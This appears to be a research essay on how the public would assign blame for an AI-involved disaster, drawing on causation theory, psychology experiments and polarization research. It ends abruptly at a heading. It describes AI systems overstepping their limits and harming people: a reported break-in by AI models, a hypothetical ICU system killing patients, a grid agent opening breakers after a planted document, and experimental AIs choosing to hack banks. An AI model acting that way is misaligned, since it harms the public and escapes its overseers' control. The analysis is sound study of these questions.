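# Would the public agree that an AI caused a disaster? Disputed causes and party politics

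## The question and the four rival explanations

After a disaster, people argue about its cause, and rarely only about the facts. If the public blames a plane crash on the pilot, airlines come under pressure to change their training, whereas blaming the manufacturer creates pressure to ground the fleet. AI systems now write and run software, handle money and operate equipment with little supervision, and one of them may well play a part in a disaster. Some people would then blame the AI itself, while others would blame a criminal who misused it, a foreign government, or a careless company. Nobody yet knows whether the public would agree on one of these explanations, or whether a split would follow party lines.

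Much thinking about AI risk depends on the answer, because many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot, meaning a harmful AI event, short of catastrophe, that moves the public or governments to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists possible warning shots, including a small disaster and an AI system that tries and fails to do something its makers did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The news site Common Dreams quoted Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called the incident "a quintessential warning shot" and asked for meaningful regulation of the most powerful models.

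### What a warning shot needs

Such an event would lead to restrictions on AI only if several conditions were met. It must come early enough for governments to respond, and suddenly enough that people do not get used to it. It must also surprise people, and someone must have a workable policy ready. People must also turn against further AI development. They may not, even if they blame an AI, because they may decide they need more AI for defense.

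The public also has to believe that AI caused the harm, whether or not it did. If an AI system blacks out a city and people blame a storm, hardly anyone will demand rules for AI. People might demand them after a blackout caused by a storm if they think an AI was responsible.

The condition could be hard to meet in a pandemic. Scientists and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19. If someone started a pandemic with an AI system's help, investigators would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and whether an AI was involved, and the pathogen itself might carry no trace of that help. The company that ran the AI might find requests in its records that revealed the AI's role, but it might not have kept them or might choose not to disclose them. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts or avoid closely monitored services.

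The history of nuclear accidents gives the condition some support. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation within two days, and the Soviet Union could not deny for long where it came from. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They also had the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already employed people who could draft a nuclear treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan, though nobody doubted which plant the radiation came from. So clear attribution (the finding, or public claim, that a particular actor caused an event) probably helps, but it is not enough by itself to produce a binding agreement.

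Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that the public will usually fail to attribute a disaster to the AI that caused it, and that a would-be warning shot will normally cause confusion. They imagine an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculated that this would minimize cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power outage and another a bad firmware update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has made up its mind or stopped following the story. The campaigners conclude that people will recognize a warning shot only if someone has taught them beforehand what it would mean.

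The details of this thought experiment make confusion more likely, since it involves many sites, several methods of killing, and no developer who comes forward. An incident at one site, announced by the developer itself, would be less confusing. Still, first explanations tend to come from people who know little and have something to protect. There is also some evidence that the reaction to an event depends on who reports it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an attacker used AI for roughly three quarters of the work and stole hundreds of millions of records. The breach drew little political reaction. The essay suggests this was partly because lesser-known security firms published the details and no leading AI company announced the case prominently. This explanation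 is plausible, but it is a guess based on a handful of cases.

Even if everyone connects a disaster with AI, they may not take it as a warning about AI systems themselves. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defense. But a faction that is already prepared to act may not need an accurate account of a disaster's cause, or even a very good one. The same page notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so.

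### Four explanations

The blame falls on different parties in the terrorist story and the intensive care story. Each story is a causal frame, an account that attributes an event to one cause and so suggests who is at fault and what should be done. Four such frames are likely to compete after a disaster involving AI.

Rogue AI means an AI system did harm by acting against or beyond what its developer and user intended. The system need not be conscious or hate anyone. Human misuse means a person deliberately used an AI system to do harm. A foreign attack means another state, or a group working for it, caused the harm, with AI as its tool or target. An accident means error, negligence or faulty equipment caused harm that no one intended.

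These are explanations that people tend to give, and they overlap. A foreign attack is often a case of misuse in which the culprit works for a government, but it has its own heading because people respond differently to a hostile state than to a criminal. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) offers a more careful classification. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and then tested her categories on a random sample of 200. Three of the categories cover intended harm (AI systems built to do harm, misuse of other AI systems, and attacks on AI systems), and three cover unintended harm (failures of the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and side effects of using an AI in a particular setting).

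Hoffmann's scheme has no category for a foreign attack, because it sorts harms by how they come about, and a state can both misuse an AI and attack one. It has no category for a rogue AI either. The closest is AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias, so harm from a system that pursued its own aim would probably be classed as unintentional, like harm from a faulty face scanner. Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard somewhere in the middle. When she had no evidence either way in such borderline cases, she assumed the harm was unintentional. That is a sensible rule for a researcher, but a frightened public may well assume the harm was intended.

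### An invented power failure

An invented case illustrates the overlap. A contractor manages part of a regional electricity grid and hands some of the work to an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. One evening the agent opens a series of circuit breakers, the switches that cut the current to a line, and the region loses power.

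Investigators establish three facts. The agent tended to exceed its instructions. An unidentified person had planted a document among the files it read, telling it to open the breakers. The contractor had removed a safety lock that would have kept the breakers closed. An agent that stuck to the contractor's instructions would have disregarded the document. Without the document, the agent would have had no prompt to touch the breakers that evening. With the lock in place, it could not have opened them.

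Each of the three is therefore a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. But people usually single out one factor as "the" cause of a blackout, which is called cause selection. Someone who focuses on the agent's tendency will call this a rogue AI. Someone who focuses on the planted document will call it human misuse, or a foreign attack if they suspect a government planted it, and someone who focuses on the missing lock will call it an accident. People who hold any of these four views can accept every fact in the investigators' report, but those who blame a foreign government must also assume that it planted the document.

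### What happened, who is responsible, and who should pay

Part of the trouble is that "What caused the blackout?" can mean several things. It can mean what opened the breakers, which engineers can often answer from equipment records. In this case, the agent sent the commands that opened them. The question can also mean who or what was responsible. Records of the commands can't settle that, because it depends on what the contractor, the agent's developer and whoever wrote the document should have done. Or it can mean who should pay, which may have a different answer.

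Courts have long had to separate these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the conventional view that legal causation has two very different requirements. Only one, "cause in fact", corresponds to a factual notion of causation. The other, which lawyers usually call proximate cause, concerns whether an act and a harm are connected closely enough for the law to hold someone liable. Further rules govern payment. The encyclopedia notes that an insurer whose policy names fire or flood has to pay for losses from those causes but not from others. Someone injured by a negligent driver may recover less money, or none, because they were negligent too.

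Suppose the contractor's insurance covers faulty equipment but excludes sabotage. The insurer then has a reason to blame the planted document, and the contractor has a reason to blame the agent, though neither disputes what happened to the breakers. The same ambiguity can affect polls. Two people asked whether AI caused the blackout may give opposite answers without disagreeing about anything, one saying yes because the agent sent the commands and the other saying no because the contractor should never have removed the lock.

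### Stone's causal stories

In 1989 the political scientist Deborah Stone published a typology of the stories people tell about the causes of public problems. It has four types, based on whether someone guided the action that led to the harm and whether someone intended the consequences.

| | Someone intended the consequences | No one intended the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause: a company goes on selling a product that it knows to be harmful | Inadvertent cause: a well-meant policy has bad side effects |
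| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: a machine, or an official who follows rules to the letter, carries out someone else's will | Accidental cause: an earthquake or a hurricane |

Stone's political argument, as Hwang (2024) summarizes it in *The complex interplay of causal narratives in public policy and political discourse*, is that causal stories assign responsibility and guide the response as well as explaining events. Changing the explanation for a problem changes who has to answer for it. Officials in Hawaii could choose between explanations in 2018, when the state sent out a false warning of an incoming missile. According to *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, a person had made the mistake, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system.

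Human misuse and foreign attack are both intentional causes and differ only in the culprit. The accident explanation does not necessarily fit Stone's category of accidental causes, which are matters of fate, such as earthquakes, for which no one is to blame. The contractor removed the lock deliberately but did not want the result, so the removal counts as an inadvertent cause, and people can be very angry about those. A failure would be an accidental cause only if no one could reasonably have prevented it.

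A rogue AI doesn't fit well into any category of Stone's typology. Stone reserved the mechanical category for things that "have no will of their own" and that people have designed, programmed or trained to carry out human intentions, whereas no person intended the result of a rogue AI's actions. One could look instead at the developer, who trained the agent on purpose but did not want a blackout. The cause would then be inadvertent and the developer answerable. One could also treat the agent as a machine that has run amok, which Stone listed with the weather among the accidental causes, and then perhaps no one is to blame. Finally, one could say that the agent guided its own action and aimed at the result. This would be an intentional cause with no human culprit, which the typology does not cover because it rests on the assumption that only people have purposes.

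Because of this misfit, someone who wants to spare the developer can describe the agent's behavior as a freak event, while someone who wants to punish the developer can describe it as a foreseeable side effect of training. Both can use the words "rogue AI". The parties won't necessarily favor different types of cause, however. Stone regarded inadvertent causes as a typical liberal explanation and intentional causes as a typical conservative one, but *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of American newspaper coverage, found both kinds of story in two papers with different politics. Over the years the coverage moved from inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand the value of vaccination, to intentional ones, such as people who deliberately spread misinformation, yet vaccination policy moved in a liberal direction. Measles is only one issue, and the pattern may differ for others.

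### Disagreement and polarization

Partisan polarization means that people's answers line up with the party they support. It can also mean the process by which the parties' supporters move apart. People can disagree about a cause without splitting along party lines. The usual measure of polarization is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on the same question.

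If a country has two parties of equal size and half of each party's supporters blame a rogue AI for the power failure, the national figure is 50 percent and the partisan gap is zero. If 80 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other blame a rogue AI, the national figure is still 50 percent, but the gap is 60 points. If the figures are 90 and 70 percent, the gap is 20 points even though large majorities of both parties agree. A headline that gives only the national figure hides the difference between the first two cases, and one that gives only the gap can hide the agreement between the parties in the third.

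People who are merely unsure, or who weigh the three facts differently, may change their minds when an investigator reports. Changing an answer is harder once it has become a mark of party membership. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that something similar happened with laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, which the world may be in a worse position to restrict since COVID-19 because the issue has become more politicized.

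Party supporters often learn their side's answer from an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or trusted commentator about what to believe. Some then hold the belief sincerely. Others may be giving that answer in surveys to show loyalty rather than report a belief, which is called expressive responding. An ordinary poll cannot distinguish the two, so a 60-point gap between parties does not by itself show how far apart people's beliefs are.

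## How people pick one cause out of many

Engineers who investigate a blackout can work out what each factor contributed, such as whether the lights would have stayed on without the planted document or with the safety lock in place. They can learn this, and use it to prevent another blackout, without naming one factor as "the" cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue more generally in *Cause and Norm* that people can predict events and decide rationally what to do without the concept of an actual cause. If so, further measurement won't reveal which of several contributing factors was the real cause. People still choose one, and psychologists have found some patterns in how they choose.

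### The but-for test and where it fails

The but-for test cannot identify a single cause of the hypothetical power failure, because the agent's tendency to exceed its instructions, the planted document and the missing lock were all necessary for it to happen.

The but-for test can also miss causes altogether. Suppose instead that the planted document was so convincing that even a well-behaved agent would have obeyed it, and that this agent's own tendency would have led it to open the breakers that evening without it. Removing just one of them, the document or the tendency, would not have prevented the blackout, so neither is a but-for cause. Only the missing lock still is, so both the saboteur and the agent's developer escape blame under the test.

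In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern show the same failure with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is a but-for cause of the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so under the test nobody caused the victory. They also borrow a well-known case from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. It would be odd to deny that she broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

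### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern address this by allowing some other facts to change before applying the test. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some such change. If five of the other voters in the 11–0 election had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Further conditions keep the definition from counting too many factors as causes, and these conditions exclude Billy.

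A factor's degree of responsibility measures how much it mattered. It is 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the factor makes the difference, or zero if the factor is not a cause. A supporter scores 1 in the 6–5 election, where k is 0, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where k is 5.

In the altered power failure, let D be the agent's tendency, F the planted document and O the missing lock. The agent acts if D or F holds, and the power fails if the agent acts and O holds. All three held that evening. The lock alone would have kept the power on, so O needs no other changes and scores 1. Removing D alone would not have prevented the failure, because the document would still have made the agent act. D makes a difference only after one other change, removing the document, so k is 1 and D scores 1/2. By the same reasoning, F also scores 1/2.

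These scores add up to 2 here because they are not shares of a fixed total. They depend on how many alternatives there were. If the saboteur had planted two documents, each sufficient by itself, then D and each document would have scored 1/3, and the missing lock would still have scored 1. In the original story, where the agent needed both the tendency and the document, all three factors score 1.

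Timing can also matter. If the equipment records show that the agent sent its commands before it opened the document, the document is in Billy's position and scores zero, while the tendency still scores 1/2. A dispute over whether the agent had gone rogue could then depend on a difference of a few seconds between two log entries.

Who planted the document doesn't affect any of these scores, so human misuse and foreign attack share the factor F. Telling these two explanations apart requires evidence about the identity and employer of whoever planted it, which the breakers, the agent and the lock can't provide.

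Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what people knew. A person's degree of blame is, roughly, the degree of responsibility they should have expected when they acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

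Suppose the contractor who removed the lock thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the agent would try to open the breakers. The contractor's responsibility is 1 and their blame is 1/20. But courts often consider what someone should have known. If a competent contractor would have put the chance at one in two, then by that standard the blame is 1/2, ten times as much. Two people could therefore agree about what caused the blackout and still disagree this much about how far the contractor is to blame.

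The scores leave out intentions, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, so a saboteur and a software flaw can get the same score. Under an alternative legal test proposed by the scholar Richard Wright, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. The document and the missing lock form such a set, and so do the tendency and the missing lock, so all three count as causes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this test with his own approach and considers a more refined definition that takes account of what is normal. He included normality because it affects which causes people name, and neither a count of changes nor Wright's test captures that effect.

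### Why people favor causes that break a norm

When a camper drops a lit match and a forest burns, people blame the match. The fire also needed oxygen, but oxygen is always in the air. People tend to pick whatever was out of the ordinary as the cause, whether it was rare or forbidden.

In a much-cited experiment, participants read a story about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist cannot write down an important message. Participants tend to say the professor caused the problem, even though both people contributed equally. They are less likely to say so if the story allows professors to take pens too.

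Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by arguing that people judge whether something caused a problem by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that their norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. It's more natural to imagine the professor following the rule and leaving the pen alone than to imagine the assistant refraining from something acceptable.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this idea into a formula and tested it. When an outcome needs two factors, each factor gets a number between 0 and 1 for how normal it seems. The causal strength of the first factor is 1 − p(1 − q), where p is its own normality and q is the normality of the other factor. A factor's causal strength therefore rises as it seems less normal and falls as the other factor seems less normal.

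The original power failure can illustrate how this leads to disagreement. Suppose the two factors are the agent's disobedience and the missing lock. An engineer who has seen contractors remove locks at every site, but has never seen software disobey, might give the missing lock a normality of 0.9 and the disobedience 0.1. For the engineer, the disobedience then has a causal strength of 0.99 and the missing lock only 0.19. A safety inspector who expects software to misbehave, and regards removing a lock as a scandal, would reverse the normality ratings, which also reverses the causal strengths. The engineer says the AI went rogue and the inspector says the contractor was negligent, though both accept every fact in the report. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

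A 2008 study of abortion and euthanasia, cited by Icard and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that moral disagreement produces causal disagreement. People with opposing moral views reached opposing conclusions about what the person who performed the act had caused. AI may well invite the same split, because people have not settled what counts as proper conduct for an AI system. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, which draws on interviews with 28 non-experts, Banks (2025) points out that a fault can be a moral matter to some people and a purely functional one to others. People who see the agent's tendency as disobedience will probably call the blackout a case of rogue AI, while those who see the tendency as a defect will probably call the blackout an accident.

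People usually rate an action as more of a cause if it broke a norm, but they rate it as less of one when another person's action would have been enough to produce the outcome. Icard and colleagues gave 426 Americans stories in which Billy and Suzy both did something, such as entering a room with a motion detector, and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Billy had caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, the average was 5.61 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.37 if he had not. When either person would have been enough, the average was 3.25 if he had broken a rule and 4.18 if he had not. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, with 370 people, in which the events were unlikely rather than against a rule.

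Taken at face value, the exception means that outrage at the planted document could make the document seem less of a cause in the altered story, where the agent would have acted anyway. I would not expect the public to judge a saboteur that leniently. Billy broke only minor rules, about things like company policy or a friend's property, and people also have a motive to find fault with those they already dislike. Some psychologists think this motive explains the whole effect, and that people first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause. Icard and colleagues reply that such a theory cannot easily explain why a rule-breaker would ever seem less of a cause, although they accept that both processes may be at work. On either account, people with different norms can disagree about the cause even when party loyalty plays no part.

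### Experiments with an AI, a user and a developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people choose a cause when one of the candidates is an AI. They ran five online experiments with paid participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. In the basic story, investigators have confirmed that a widely used AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, with losses in the millions. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

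The first experiment had 50 participants. In its story, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out by itself that hacking bank accounts is the best way to do it. Participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. In explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned intent and foreseeability (26 percent of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20 percent) and the breaking of norms (18 percent).

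The next three experiments, with about 160 participants each, varied who chose the crime, swapped the roles of human and AI, and added a developer. The table gives rounded average ratings for causality, blame and foreseeability, in that order.

| What happens in the story | AI | Human user | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI chooses to hack (first experiment) | 80, 78, 68 | 42, 45, 38 | – |
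| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 62, 47, 52 | 82, 87, 81 | – |
| User asks for money; AI chooses to hack (second experiment) | 80, 74, 69 | 51, 50, 42 | – |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack for it | 78, 73, 69 | 48, 49, 41 | – |
| AI orders a human to hack the bank | 56, 57, 65 | 84, 87, 76 | – |
| AI asks a human for money; human chooses to hack | 27, 26, 32 | 93, 94, 81 | – |
| User orders the hack; developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 54, 49, 53 | 86, 88, 71 | 78, 78, 81 |

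In the second row, a user misused an AI to commit a theft, and participants held the user mainly responsible even though the AI carried it out. In earlier research on chains of two people, participants usually saw the person who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI following orders does not seem free to refuse, so responsibility passes back to whoever gave the order.

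The third and fourth rows describe what most people would call a rogue AI, and participants held the AI mainly responsible in both. In the fourth, Brown only tells the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI starts seeking money to gain influence. The ratings barely differed between this AI and the one that takes a criminal shortcut to an innocent goal, although one might expect a power-seeking AI to alarm people more. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

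Participants still rated humans as more of a cause than AIs in the same position. A human who chose to hack scored 93 for causality, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice. A human who vaguely asked for money scored 51, compared with 27 for an AI that made the same request.

The developer in the last row had discovered during testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated the developer as almost as much a cause of the harm as the criminal user, and as better able to foresee it. In another story from the same experiment, the AI chose to hack and the developer had failed to run adequate safety tests. Participants gave the AI and the developer similar ratings for causality. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does. These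 participants showed little sign of such a gap, since they were willing to hold both the AI and its developer responsible.

The same experiment shows that people's choice of cause can depart far from the but-for test. When the user ordered the hack, participants put the likelihood of the theft at 59 without the user and 24 without the AI. By these estimates the AI made more difference, but participants rated the user as a much greater cause.

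In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description cut the user's causality rating from 51 to 25, though the user had done the same thing as before. The tool scored 78 and the language model 69. A company or a lawyer might therefore shift responsibility by describing an AI system in more detail, without disputing any facts.

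Describing AI in human-like terms seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans rank users, developers and AI systems by their responsibility for various harms, before and after reading about AI. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think", and others read a version without such language. The wording had little or no effect on the rankings. Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, but they held users and developers about as responsible as before. This is mildly discouraging for campaigners who hope to prepare the public to recognize a warning shot, although a single reading session is a weak test of a long campaign.

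Carro and Lagnado's results are a reasonable guide to people's first reactions when the facts are clear, but a real disaster would differ from the Zonda story in important ways. Participants learned from the outset what the investigators had confirmed, and nobody in the story disputed it. The harm was financial, and no foreign government was among the suspects. Participants could also give every party a high rating, whereas people tend to demand one culprit in a public argument. Individual answers also varied widely, even though all participants had read the same page. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the user's causality rating, a measure of spread around the average, was 33 points. Some participants must have thought Brown had almost nothing to do with the theft, while others thought he was a major cause of it.

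### When people blame the human more

Older research seems to point the other way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2019), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the manufacturers.

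The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little real control. She based the idea on the history of accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, not on experiments.

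The car study and the bank study are consistent, since in both, people blame a machine that errs alone and are more lenient toward it when a human has also erred. In the car study, participants blamed a machine that made the only driving error. In the bank study, they likewise blame the AI when Brown innocently asks for money and it turns to crime, because only the AI has done wrong. When Brown orders the hack, both have done wrong, and the AI's blame falls from 74 to 47.

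The crumple zone fits the bank experiments less well. In the story about inadequate safety tests, Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI running, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. He would be easy to blame for poor supervision, but participants rated him as less of a cause than in the version with no developer, perhaps because they saw the developer as a better human to blame. It may also matter that Brown was an ordinary customer, while Elish's operators were professionals whose job was to control a machine.

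Other studies have had mixed results. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, some research on automated vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human, a study of farming found that people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision, and a study of healthcare found little difference. The setting evidently matters a good deal, so reactions to a hacked bank may not carry over to a pandemic or a failed power grid.

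### Whether blaming an AI is useful

Many scholars regard blaming an AI as scapegoating because it draws attention away from the people who designed and deployed the system. In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that an AI cannot be morally responsible, but they argue that institutions should treat the public's blame as a clue to what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of blame. Complaints about having no idea how the system works point to a lack of transparency, complaints that nobody could overrule it point to a loss of human control, and complaints that it did something unforgivable point to a breach of shared moral standards.

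This is a sensible way to read complaints from people who have dealt with a system themselves, such as patients or bank customers. It would work less well after a disaster that most people know only from the news, because their complaints may repeat what a company or a politician told them. A company might want people to believe that "the algorithm decided." Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment is another reason for caution, since blame for the user fell sharply when the story merely described the AI in two parts.

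Killoran and Park's leading example shows the difficulty. In 2023, the families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had wrongly denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew it had a 90 percent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The families' anger at the algorithm is a good reason to investigate how the company used it, but only evidence about how the reviewers worked can show whether they or the algorithm actually made the decisions.

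## Why the same evidence can divide people

Even if investigators publish good evidence about a disaster and everyone reads it, people may end up further apart than before, and the gap may follow party lines. They may distrust whoever published the evidence, want a particular answer, or follow their party's leaders. They may also agree on what happened but blame the other side for it, or tell a pollster something they don't believe. These reasons can all look the same in a single poll, but a more trusted investigator would help with only some of them.

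### Distrust of the source

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Two people might each see a 50 percent chance (odds of 1 to 1) that an AI model acted on its own. An official report then concludes that it did. The first person thinks officials would be four times as likely to write this if it were true than if it were false, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The second thinks officials would be twice as likely to write it if it were false, because it shifts blame away from them, so the odds become 1 to 2, or 33 percent. After reading the same report, the two are 47 points apart.

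Neither person has made an arithmetic mistake, and they may even agree about how officials behave. Perhaps both think an honest office would blame the model 80 percent of the time if the model had acted on its own and 20 percent of the time if it had not. Both would put those figures at 30 and 60 percent for an office with something to hide. If the first person is sure the office is honest and the second is sure it isn't, they reach the 80 and 33 percent above. Someone who thought the two kinds of office equally likely would move only to 58 percent.

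Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people with opposing views can follow Bayes' rule and still both grow more confident after seeing the same evidence. Many psychologists had treated this pattern as plainly irrational. It can arise if the evidence also depends on a third factor that people disagree about. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead, but Alice believes Smith is playing white and Bob believes Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

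In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Perhaps supporters expected breakdowns and took the containment as proof that the safeguards worked, while opponents thought a safe plant would not break down at all. A near miss with an AI agent could divide people in the same way. If a safety lock stops an agent from blacking out a city, some people will be impressed that the lock worked, while others will be alarmed that it was needed.

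Jern and colleagues claim only that the older experiments cannot rule out this explanation. To test whether people can reason this way, they gave 417 participants an invented medical case. The patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result named a common disease and the other a rare one, so Bayes' rule implied that participants should become more confident in their first diagnosis. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control condition where the results should have canceled out.

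In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and got a similar result, 45 percent against 31. But the average change in confidence was about the same as in the control condition, so people diverged less than they should have under Bayes' rule. This is mildly reassuring, although the disease was invented, so participants had little at stake.

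There is also a philosophical objection, which Dorst describes in *Rational Polarization*. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person's current opinion must match their own estimate of their future rational opinion. People therefore can't rationally expect the evidence to push them in a particular direction, whatever their background beliefs or their trust in the source. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

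The objection can be tested. By the figures above, the second reader, who thinks the office has something to hide, should become 64 percent confident that the model acted on its own if the report clears it. A reader who would have dropped to 33 percent whatever the officials concluded is not following Bayes' rule. Researchers can also show different people the same finding, attributed to different investigators. If distrust is the problem, people should find it more persuasive when it comes from an investigator they trust. Suppose a second investigator also concludes that the model acted on its own, and both readers think that conclusion is four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Their confidence would then rise to 94 and 67 percent. They would still disagree, but both would think the model had probably acted on its own.

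### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means distorting the evidence in favor of a conclusion one would like to be true. It is hard to distinguish from distrust. A Republican who dismisses a report from a Democratic administration may do so because they want it to be wrong, or because they sincerely believe such reports are unreliable.

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to separate the two in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on political topics such as crime, climate change and gun laws. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

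Participants had just said that higher and lower were equally likely, so they could not infer anything about the source from the message. Someone following Bayes' rule would have trusted both messages equally. Participants instead thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that did not. The effect was larger among stronger partisans and appeared again in a new sample a year later. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them.

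This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the 9-point effect is moderate. It could not by itself produce a 60-point gap between parties, although it might build up over many news stories.

Motives may also matter less when people weigh new evidence than when they form their first impression. Gelpí and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,206 Americans, on questions such as whether human activity or natural geology had made a lake acidic. Some participants learned that their taxes would rise by 5 percent if one type of cause was responsible. This had no clear effect on how they responded to the test results. But liberals and moderates started out more inclined to blame human activity, while conservatives favored neither cause.

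Motivated reasoning could divide people over the cause of an AI disaster even if such an event were entirely new to them. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a conceptual essay, distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes. Motivated reasoning requires no existing belief, only a sense of which answer suits one's group.

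*Bayesian or biased*, a study of how people update political beliefs, found that analytic thinkers tended to reach conclusions closer to what Bayes' rule required. It found little evidence that they were more politically biased than other people, as some researchers have suggested they are.

### Elite cues

Most people will not know on the first day which explanation of an AI disaster suits their party. They may learn it from party leaders. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014), which reports a survey experiment about an energy law, describes how people may back a policy they would otherwise have opposed because their party endorses it. The endorsements did not influence participants whom the researchers encouraged to be accurate.

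Political leaders can also influence what people blame for a disaster. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, national politicians blamed the slow federal response on Louisiana's state government, which they said had failed to call for help. People who followed the news closely were more likely to accept this account, and the effect was strongest among Republicans, who had a reason to welcome it because their party held the White House.

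Timing helps to show whether cues from political leaders created a partisan gap. If they did, the gap should appear after the leaders speak and be wider among people who heard them. A gap that existed beforehand needs another explanation. Experiments can test the effect of cues more directly by randomly choosing who sees an endorsement.

### Selective attribution

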